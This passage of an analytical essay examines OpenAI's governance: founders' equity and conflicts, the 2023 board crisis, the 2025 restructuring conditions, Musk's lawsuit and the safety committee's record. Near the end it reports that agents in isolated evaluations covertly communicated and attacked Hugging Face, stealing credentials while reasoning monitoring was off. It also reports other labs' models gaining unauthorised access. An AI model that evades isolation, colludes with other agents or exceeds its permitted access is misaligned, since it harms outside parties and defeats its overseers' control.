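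Brockman most likely wrote the entry during the talks with Musk, when everyone involved was openly planning a for-profit. In it he was weighing Musk's terms for a company, which Musk withdrew on 20 September. Atkins (2026), in *'What Will Take Me To $1B?'*, places the line just days after Brockman told Musk that OpenAI would stay a non-profit. The order of events matters more than the month, because Atkins's order makes it look as if Brockman was privately going back on his word.

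At the trial Brockman described the entry as a "fork in the road" between giving Musk total control and raising money without him. He said a billion dollars would have made all the "blood, sweat and tears" worthwhile. He also testified that his financial interests came second to the mission and still do, according to *Greg Brockman Defends $30B OpenAI Stake*.

Brockman may have been referring to the effect of Musk's majority when he mentioned "the economics", since it roughly doubled the value the company had to reach for Brockman's stake to be worth $1 billion. With 11.01% of the company, he would have had $1 billion once it was worth about $9.1 billion. If the four founders had divided their combined 84.23% equally, he would have had about 21% and reached $1 billion when the company was worth about $4.7 billion.

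Brockman therefore had both a public-spirited reason and a selfish reason to refuse Musk. His decision doesn't show which one moved him, and he may not have known himself. His journal entry is good evidence that he was thinking about a fortune while choosing a structure for OpenAI. It is much weaker evidence that he would have chosen differently if no fortune had been at stake, since people use journals to try out thoughts they never act on.

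A better test would be a case in which the mission and the money conflicted. Molo, Musk's lawyer, tried to present one by asking Brockman why he had not given the charity the $29 billion he now had beyond his original billion. Brockman conceded that he had not. Sherwood News adds that he said he had asked Altman how to donate, and that Altman promised to get back to him.

What Brockman does with his shares in 2026 reveals little about his reasons in 2017, however dramatic Molo's question was. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Brockman told the court that when he received the stake, there was no sign that OpenAI would ever succeed financially. His failure to donate a much smaller sum is more awkward for him. While asking Marissa Mayer, then head of Yahoo, for a donation in 2015, he wrote that he would give $100,000 himself, but he acknowledged at the trial that he never had.

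### What each side quoted from the journal

In notes dated 6 November 2017, around the time of a meeting with Musk, Brockman wrote that he and Sutskever had concluded over breakfast that "we truly want the b-corp". Musk's lawyers quoted Brockman's remark that if they announced their commitment to the non-profit and became a company three months later, "then it was a lie".

In the longer extract that OpenAI published, Brockman was deciding not to promise something he might not do, which is to his credit. He planned to say only that they had concerns and wanted to see how fundraising went. But the extract also includes the line "the true answer is that we want him out" and a prediction that Musk would "correctly" say they had not been honest with him.

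Brockman also wrote that it would be "pretty morally bankrupt" to take the non-profit from Musk and convert it without him. According to *OpenAI Co-Founder Greg Brockman Defends Company’s For-Profit Pivot*, he said in court that he had been thinking of voting Musk off the board, which would have served the mission but made it "hard to look at yourself in the mirror". His explanation is only partly convincing, because the entry explicitly mentions the conversion. However, the founders did not vote Musk out. He left in February 2018, and when they set up the company the next year, they offered him equity, which he declined.

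Each side left out passages that hurt its case. OpenAI accused Musk of cherry-picking, but its own post omitted the "$1B" line, which the judge had quoted the day before. The extracts also do not settle whether Brockman promised Musk that OpenAI would stay a non-profit. Roytburg writes that Brockman and Altman assured Musk of this at the November meeting, but Yuan (2026) reports in *Personal diary of OpenAI’s Brockman revealed to US jury in Musk lawsuit* that Brockman testified he never made that commitment. The notes OpenAI published report Musk's side of the conversation at length and contain no such assurance, but OpenAI chose which notes to publish.

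The trial did little to resolve this. Sam Brunson, a professor of non-profit law, told Roytburg that it was hard to see how Musk had been defrauded unless someone had explicitly promised him there would never be a for-profit subsidiary. Musk dropped his fraud claims on the eve of the trial, and the jury rejected the remaining claims because he had filed them too late.

### Altman's missing stake

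In August 2018 Altman sent Musk draft terms for the new company and wrote that he did not expect to take any equity. He said he was not doing this for the money and liked the idea of being "completely unconflicted". But he added that if OpenAI turned out to be building something valuable that was not AGI, "then maybe I'd want equity then".

That last condition weakens the gesture, because someone who may ask for shares later already has an interest in their value. He would also be the one judging whether OpenAI was still on course for AGI.

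In October 2022 Altman texted Musk, "I personally have no equity and never have." He has said much the same in public, according to Quartz (2026). He may have meant only that he held no shares in his own name. But he had an indirect stake through Y Combinator, which gave him some conflict of interest.

Altman's other investments create a different problem, because some of those companies do business with OpenAI. When OpenAI agreed in 2024 to use content from Reddit, it disclosed that Altman was a Reddit shareholder and said that another executive had led the deal and the independent directors had approved it. Brockman held stakes in the chip-maker Cerebras and the data-centre company CoreWeave while OpenAI made deals with both, and he took part in the discussions, according to Sherwood News. He said he believed he had told Zilis, then a director, about his holdings. *OpenAI’s president does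 “all the things,” except answer a question* reports that he also had a 1% stake in Altman's family office, so he may gain when Altman's investments do well.

Refusing equity in OpenAI does not remove this kind of conflict and can make it worse. Suppose an executive owns 2% of a supplier, and OpenAI overpays that supplier by $100 million. Ignoring tax, the executive gains $2 million. If he also owns 3.5% of OpenAI, roughly the share that Brockman's $30 billion represents, he loses $3.5 million through that stake and has a reason to bargain hard. An executive with no OpenAI shares has no such loss. There is no evidence that Altman or Brockman arranged an overpayment, and independent directors can prevent one by handling such deals themselves.

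It also does not resolve doubts that were not about money. In September 2017, for example, Brockman and Sutskever asked Altman whether AGI was "truly your primary motivation" and how it connected to his political goals.

Mira Murati, who was OpenAI's chief technology officer, raised a more specific doubt in sworn testimony shown at the trial. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Under Threat of Perjury* that Murati said Altman told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip review by an internal safety board. Asked whether he was telling the truth, she said "no". Her testimony calls for some caution because she now runs a competing lab, but she was under oath and describing her own conversation with Altman. If she is right, Altman misled a colleague about safety even though he owned no shares that would rise when the model came out. He might have wanted to beat a competitor or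 avoid a delay.

Musk's case is similar. He declined shares in OpenAI's company, asked in 2019 for its announcement to say that he had no financial interest, and wanted any damages from his lawsuit to go to the charity. OpenAI's lawyers still accused him of trying to hurt a rival, and his ownership of xAI made the accusation plausible. Fortune (2026) reported that Altman told the jury that Musk "abandoned us" when he withdrew his money and commitment.

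### Shares in return for silence

Equity can also influence people after they leave. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing staff to promise never to criticise it. Those who refused could lose their vested equity, which they had already earned. The agreement also barred those who signed from revealing that it existed.

Altman responded that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so. He said he had not known about the provision and was embarrassed by it. Piper then published company documents that gave OpenAI the power to take back equity and bore his signature. The signature does not prove that he lied, because executives sign many documents they have not read closely, but he was still responsible for the terms. OpenAI soon told former employees that it would not enforce the terms.

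Someone with $2 million in vested equity and a 30% chance of losing it for speaking out faces an expected cost of $600,000. The cost rises with the company's value, so it would be highest when the lab was most powerful and a warning mattered most. A charity that paid only salaries would have much less to take away from someone who had already left. A company can also avoid the problem by giving up any right to cancel shares that its staff have earned.

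Former employees are among the few people who know how a lab makes its safety decisions and no longer depend on it for a job. Nobody can count the warnings they might have given without OpenAI's threat to cancel their shares. The threat may have worked even if the company never cancelled any, because it had no reason to act against people who kept quiet.

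## Can a non-profit hold its company to the mission?

On 17 November 2023, the directors of OpenAI's charity dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. They had the authority to do so because the charity controlled the company. The investors had no vote, and Microsoft, which had agreed to invest about $13 billion, had no seat on the board. Five days later, Altman was back as chief executive, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him were leaving the board.

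### Five days in November

The board had six members, including Altman and Brockman. The other four voted to dismiss Altman: Sutskever; Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. They announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them, but gave no examples. Brockman lost his position as chairman and resigned from the company the same day.

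OpenAI was in the middle of a tender offer, in which outside investors buy shares from employees. The price valued the company at about $86 billion, and some employees stood to make millions of dollars. The buyers were unlikely to go ahead if the company collapsed.

On 20 November Microsoft said it would hire Altman and Brockman to lead a new research group, and its chief technology officer promised to match the pay of any colleagues who joined them. OpenAI's employees wrote to the board that they might leave for Microsoft unless every director resigned and Altman and Brockman returned. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed, including Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss Altman three days earlier.

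According to the staff letter, the directors had told managers that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". If they said this, they described the charity's legal position fairly. OpenAI had warned its investors in 2019 that the mission came before their money, and a charity that exists to make AGI safe has to be willing to lose its company.

But destroying OpenAI would not have stopped its work. Microsoft had the computers, a licence to much of the technology and, potentially, most of the staff. Directors who cared only about safety had to compare Altman running OpenAI under some kind of charitable board with Altman working at Microsoft with no such board. They could reasonably have decided that letting him return was better for the mission.

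D'Angelo stayed on the new board, which Taylor chaired. The law firm WilmerHale, which OpenAI hired to investigate, concluded that the old directors had acted within their discretion but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the old directors removed him because trust had broken down, not because they were concerned about product safety. Other accounts give more weight to complaints from senior staff about how Altman handled safety.

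The Markup (2025) described the episode as a dispute between OpenAI's non-profit and for-profit arms, but the two sides were less separate than that suggests, since Altman sat on the charity's board with the people who dismissed him. The crisis tested whether the charity could replace the chief executive, which was its main means of control, and in practice it could not. It was a poor test of whether a charity can stop a dangerous product, because no particular release was in dispute.

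### Loyalty or money?

OpenAI has presented the staff letter as an outpouring of support. In a May 2025 letter to Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, its lawyers called critics' claim that the employees had been protecting their shares "outrageous" and said there was "zero support" for it (OpenAI, 2025).

A former employee who had signed the letter called this "a blatant lie". The former employee said people had "millions of dollars on the line" and kept asking one another how the dismissal would affect the share sale. But they also recalled that many colleagues did not really trust Altman and signed because they thought the company would otherwise collapse.

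Wanting to save the company is consistent with both explanations, since an employee might have believed OpenAI was the lab most likely to build AGI safely or might have been waiting to sell $2 million of shares. Signing the letter carried little risk in either case, because Microsoft had offered the employees jobs. Refusing was probably harder once several hundred colleagues had signed.

Comparing employees who had large holdings with those who had small ones could reveal little about their motives, because so many people signed. Suppose half of the 770 employees had a lot of money at stake. Even if all 385 of them signed, which is the assumption most favourable to the money explanation, at least 315 (82%) of the other 385 must have signed too. Some of those with less to lose may have hoped for shares later, however.

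Employees' motives would have been easier to judge if the investors had promised to complete the share sale whoever ran OpenAI. Employees who cared mainly about the money would then have had less reason to want Altman back. Without that promise, employees had reason to sign whether they cared more about the mission or the money.

### Who can sue?

OpenAI answers to two state attorneys general because its charity is a Delaware corporation that operates in California. Under Californian law, the attorney general has "primary responsibility" for supervising charitable trusts, including charities from other states that do business there, according to the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). In Delaware, the attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries. OpenAI's beneficiaries are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings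 completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

It is strange for a state official to represent humanity, as Kathy Jennings did in this matter. She answers to the voters of Delaware, which has about a million people. Bonta's voters in California benefit from OpenAI's jobs and taxes. His agreement with the company begins with several paragraphs on OpenAI's contribution to the state's economy, and its first condition is that OpenAI keep its headquarters there. These facts don't show that either official bargained badly over safety, but both had interests that most of the beneficiaries do not share.

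Other people can complain to an attorney general, but they usually cannot sue on the charity's behalf. The judge in Musk's case held that Musk lacked standing to sue for the non-profit, according to a court filing by OpenAI (2026). Musk could go to trial only over his own gifts. In April 2025, Attorney General Bonta declined to join Musk's lawsuit.

### The campaign against conversion

Two groups pressed the attorneys general to act against OpenAI's December 2024 plan. EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 60 Californian civic groups, wanted an independent charity to take over the non-profit's assets. LAist reported that the coalition cited the health insurer Blue Cross of California, which endowed two independent foundations when it became a for-profit company in the 1990s. Not For Private Gain focused on control of the technology.

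OpenAI's May 2025 decision to leave the charity in control did not satisfy the campaign Not For Private Gain, which argued that five of the six legal safeguards it had identified were still at risk. Its main concern was that the law would no longer require the company's directors to put the mission ahead of profit, as the old company's operating agreement had. The charity could dismiss directors who cared too much about profit, but those directors would have been acting legally.

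The campaign also thought that the attorneys general, who supervise charities, would lose influence. While OpenAI's charity managed the business directly, their authority also covered much of the business. A charity that only appoints directors makes far fewer decisions for the attorneys general to examine, and enforcing the company's stated purpose is left to its shareholders.

OpenAI gave its fullest reply in the letter to Bonta, though OpenAI wrote it to answer EyesOnOpenAI's petition. It said that it was meeting its legal obligations and would continue to, that the charity would be able to dismiss the new company's directors, and that its unusual structure had kept many potential investors away. The last claim surprised people who remembered a Bloomberg report that investors had wanted more shares in the 2024 funding round than OpenAI was selling. Both can be true, because a round can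 attract more money than the company is seeking even if some investors refuse to take part.

OpenAI also accused its critics of repeating the arguments of competitors, above all Musk's. Not For Private Gain replied that no one who signed its letters worked for a competitor and that it had taken no money from competitors. Musk's motives have no bearing on whether directors should put safety before profit. The difficulty with investors is more relevant, but it is mainly a reason to offer them ordinary shares. It does little to justify letting directors weigh those investors' returns against the risk of an accident.

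### The conditions of October 2025

Jennings reviewed the restructuring for more than a year and hired the investment bank Moelis to advise on whether the charity was getting a fair price. In late October 2025 she and Bonta each agreed not to object, on conditions that overlap a good deal.

| Subject | California | Delaware |
|---|---|---|
| Company's directors | Only the charity appoints them, and it can remove them, as long as it keeps its special Class N shares | Only the charity appoints them, and it can remove them |
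| Mission | Identical to the charity's; the company publishes the OpenAI Charter as its guide | Identical to the charity's; the company follows the Charter's principles |
| Safety and security decisions | Directors may consider only the mission | The same |
| Safety and Security Committee | A committee of the charity; it can halt a release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it, and a contract gives it a right of approval | A committee of the charity, with the same power to halt a release |
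| Committee's chair | Stays off the company's board but can attend its meetings and receives its information | The same |
| Separate directors | Within a year, one current director besides the chair serves only on the charity's board | Within a year, at least two directors, including the chair, stay off the company's board |
| Help for the charity | The company provides staff, technology and services free; the charity's board has the last word on what it needs | Access to staff, research and technology, and continuing support |
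| Charity's consent | The company needs it to change its mission, sell itself or, with some exceptions, issue new shares that can elect directors | No separate condition |
| Independence | Most of the company's directors are independent; directors on both boards take yearly training in their duties | No separate condition |
| Reporting | A public report at least once a year; charity directors available to meet the attorney general twice a year and senior executives every quarter | No separate condition |
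| Notice | 21 days before the charity agrees to a change of control, of mission or of its right to appoint directors, or to a move out of California | Advance notice of significant changes in governance |
| Other | Headquarters in California; continued work to reduce risks to teenagers | No separate condition |

The rule on safety decisions matters most. In the earlier example of a risky release, the directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation could weigh the lab's $700 million gain against the harm to the world, but OpenAI's directors must ignore the gain. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) called the outcome "a substantial improvement" on the original plan, largely because of this rule and the committee's power to halt a release.

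However, the rule covers only "safety and security issues", a term OpenAI has not publicly defined. Lobbying against a safety law would probably fall outside it, as the campaign pointed out, so directors could still consider profit when deciding whether to lobby. The committee's powers also depend partly on a September 2024 board document that OpenAI has kept private.

Shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any 12 months. If the Foundation votes its 26% stake against a removal, the others need about 90% of the remaining shares to win. That threshold falls as new share issues dilute the Foundation, and would be about 78% if its stake were 15%. The Foundation could appoint replacements who shared its views, so the other shareholders could use this power more to harass the board than to control it.

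The charity could also surrender control voluntarily. California's agreement lets the charity's board decide whether to give up the Class N shares, and most of that board's members also sit on the company's board. Bonta's office would get 21 days' notice of a change of control, and OpenAI would have to pay for any experts the office hired to review the deal. But Bonta could not veto the change, and if he objected he would have to persuade a court.

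The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen thought the charity's control was "illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the company. The board's removal of the chief executive in November 2023 is evidence that it had at least tried to impose its judgement. Since September 2024 the charity's safety committee has also been able to delay a single model without removing the chief executive, a power that the conditions preserved. Using that power is much less likely to provoke mass threats of resignation, like those 700 people made in 2023.

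### A verdict on timing

Musk had told the court that OpenAI might never get the attorneys general's approval. Once OpenAI got it, his lawsuit was the main remaining threat to the new structure. Of his 26 claims, four were still set for trial in April 2026, according to OpenAI's filing. After he dropped the fraud claims, breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment remained. He argued that his gifts had come with a binding charitable purpose, that Altman and Brockman had violated it, and that they had enriched themselves at the charity's expense. He also accused Microsoft of helping them.

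Musk wanted the court to undo the for-profit structure, remove Altman from the board and order up to $150 billion to be paid to charity. His damages expert attributed $134 billion of OpenAI's value to his donations of $38 million, or about $3,500 for every dollar he gave.

Musk had three years to sue over a breach of charitable trust, and he filed in 2024. According to the Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026), he argued that the breach was not complete, or that he did not know of it, until Microsoft's 2023 investment removed the profit caps. OpenAI replied that his direct donations had stopped in 2017 and that it had set up its company in 2019. Judge Gonzalez Rogers twice refused to decide herself whether he had sued too late, because the answer depended on disputed facts.

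On 18 May 2026 the nine jurors found unanimously that Musk had sued too late, and they did not answer the other questions on the verdict form. Their verdict was advisory, but the judge adopted it at once and dismissed the claims, including the one against Microsoft. She said a "substantial amount of evidence" supported the jury (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*).

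William Savitt, who led OpenAI's defence, called the decision "substantive" and said the jury had found Musk's stories to be "not facts". Musk's lawyer correctly replied that the jury had made no finding on breach of charitable trust. To decide that Musk's claim was late, the jurors had to reject his account of when he could have sued. They did not have to decide whether Altman and Brockman had done anything wrong, so the verdict does not rule out a breach in 2019.

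Musk dismissed the verdict as a technicality and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states (The Decoder, 2026). *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about antitrust claims* (Swift, 2026) reported that eight days later his lawyers were preparing the appeal and a possible second phase of the case on his antitrust claims. The appeal looks difficult because appeals courts seldom overturn findings of fact. It may also be slow, since a losing party normally cannot appeal until the trial court has dealt with every claim, unless the judge enters an early judgment on some of them.

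### The first year under the conditions

The condition on separate directors is the easiest to check. For most of the year Kolter, the safety committee's chair, was still the only separate director. In July 2026 OpenAI added two financial executives, David Vélez and Robin Vince, to both boards. Not For Private Gain (2026) noted that the two executives run companies that are large enough customers for OpenAI to profile them on its website.

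On 9 September, about six weeks before the deadline, Paul Christiano joined the charity's board but not the company's. He had worked on AI safety at OpenAI and was one of the first trustees of Anthropic's trust, so he is unusually well qualified to question a release. His appointment clearly met Delaware's condition. California's wording is less clear, because it called for one "current" director to serve only on the charity's board, and Christiano was new. Even OpenAI's critics, however, accepted that he satisfied it. The share of the charity's directors who also sit on the company's board fell only from seven in eight to nine in eleven.

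Those critics published *OpenAI Report Card* around the anniversary of the deal. EyesOnOpenAI probably wrote it, since the writers cite their own May 2026 letter to Bonta and repeat the coalition's complaints. They judged that OpenAI had met the minimum requirements for control by the non-profit "but not the intent".

They also objected to a $20 billion contract with the chip-maker Cerebras, which OpenAI signed about two months after the agreement. Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo all held shares in Cerebras, a conflict of interest that does not prove the price was bad. Russell reported in *OpenAI skeptics ask Calif. AG Bonta to investigate execs' ties* that EyesOnOpenAI had asked Bonta to investigate. California's agreement requires a majority of independent directors but lets the company's board decide who is independent. That is a weak check when board members invest in the company's suppliers.

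Critics also complained that OpenAI had dropped the word "safety" from its mission statement. This may matter less than it sounds, because California's agreement preserves the mission in the charity's certificate of incorporation, and the directors' duty on safety does not depend on how OpenAI words its statement elsewhere. The critics raised a more serious point when they said that OpenAI had dissolved four safety teams in about two years, since the committee relies on employees to find the dangers it is supposed to review.

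Kolter's testimony at the trial is some evidence that the committee has used its powers. He said it had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, and that on many other occasions its requests for information had held up a release and nobody had resisted. After this testimony, Weissman could no longer say that there was no evidence of the charity imposing its values. But the public does not know which models Kolter meant, how long they were delayed or whether OpenAI changed them.

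A much harder test came in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI was running cybersecurity evaluations in which its AI agents were supposed to work in isolation. According to Not For Private Gain, around 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, stealing internal credentials and copying private code.

Staff had several chances to stop this. One team had noticed agents communicating as early as May. On 27 June OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to the evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI repaired it and resumed the evaluations three days later. The company's system for monitoring the agents' reasoning was not running on these tests. OpenAI did not realise its own models were responsible until a week after the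 attack, which Hugging Face had already made public.

These were decisions about safety and security. The committee had the authority to review how OpenAI developed and released its models, but the public does not know whether anyone told it about the warning signs. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the committee had its own staff to help its part-time members. If it has none, the charity is at least partly responsible, because California's agreement requires the company to provide reasonable help for free and lets the charity's board make the final decision on how much is needed.

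OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot" and said the committee would oversee its investigation. On 18 August it promised new safeguards, slower training and an update to its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to decide whether a model is safe enough to release. It had last revised the policy in April 2025, before the restructuring. After the attack, it urged California's governor to strengthen the state's AI safety law with shutdown controls and independent audits.

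In February, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had already claimed that OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex without the safeguards the framework required. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI replied that the wording was "ambiguous" and that the extra safeguards applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods, which it said this model could not do. That explanation may be correct, but a company that interprets its own ambiguous rule in its favour needs an outside body to check the interpretation. The committee could do this if it explained its decisions.

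In late September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported that OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November and said its stricter requirements were slowing releases. Shelving a finished model is expensive, so the decision is evidence of caution, but it is evidence of the charity's control only if the committee had a part in it.

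California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times. The state had agreed to the restructuring little more than a year earlier.

### How much depends on legal form?

The Hugging Face attack is weak evidence against control by a charity, because models from Anthropic and Meta also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. A trust elects most of Anthropic's directors, and Meta is an ordinary company. Not For Private Gain acknowledged the incidents at both labs but considered OpenAI's the most serious. One or two incidents at each lab are too few to show which structure makes people more careful, especially when the labs also differ in their models, their tests and how much they disclose.

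Any lab could have faced much of the official response. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, demanded documents on safety incidents from both OpenAI and Anthropic in October 2026. A state can also accuse an ordinary company of inadequate safeguards, and such a company can shelve a model because it fears lawsuits or angry customers.

The 2023 staff revolt at OpenAI depended partly on the organisation's legal form. Employees had shares to sell only because the charity had set up a company, and staff at a lab that paid only salaries would not have had that financial motive. Microsoft would still have offered them jobs, and they might have found the offer even more tempting. The directors of an ordinary company might also have given in to a threat from nine-tenths of the staff, but they could have asked large shareholders for support, whereas OpenAI's directors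 had no backers with money or votes.

The bargain with the two attorneys general depended almost entirely on OpenAI's legal form. OpenAI could not end its charity's control without satisfying them, and they used that power to obtain a duty to ignore profit in safety decisions and to keep the committee that can halt a release under the charity's control. By contrast, few people noticed when xAI dropped its public purpose. The attorneys general would have had no comparable power over OpenAI if its charity had merely operated alongside the company.

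Those powers will not be properly tested until the committee blocks a model that managers, staff and investors badly want to release. Kolter testified that nobody had resisted the committee's delays, which could mean that OpenAI's managers accept its authority or that it has not yet asked them for anything they would refuse.
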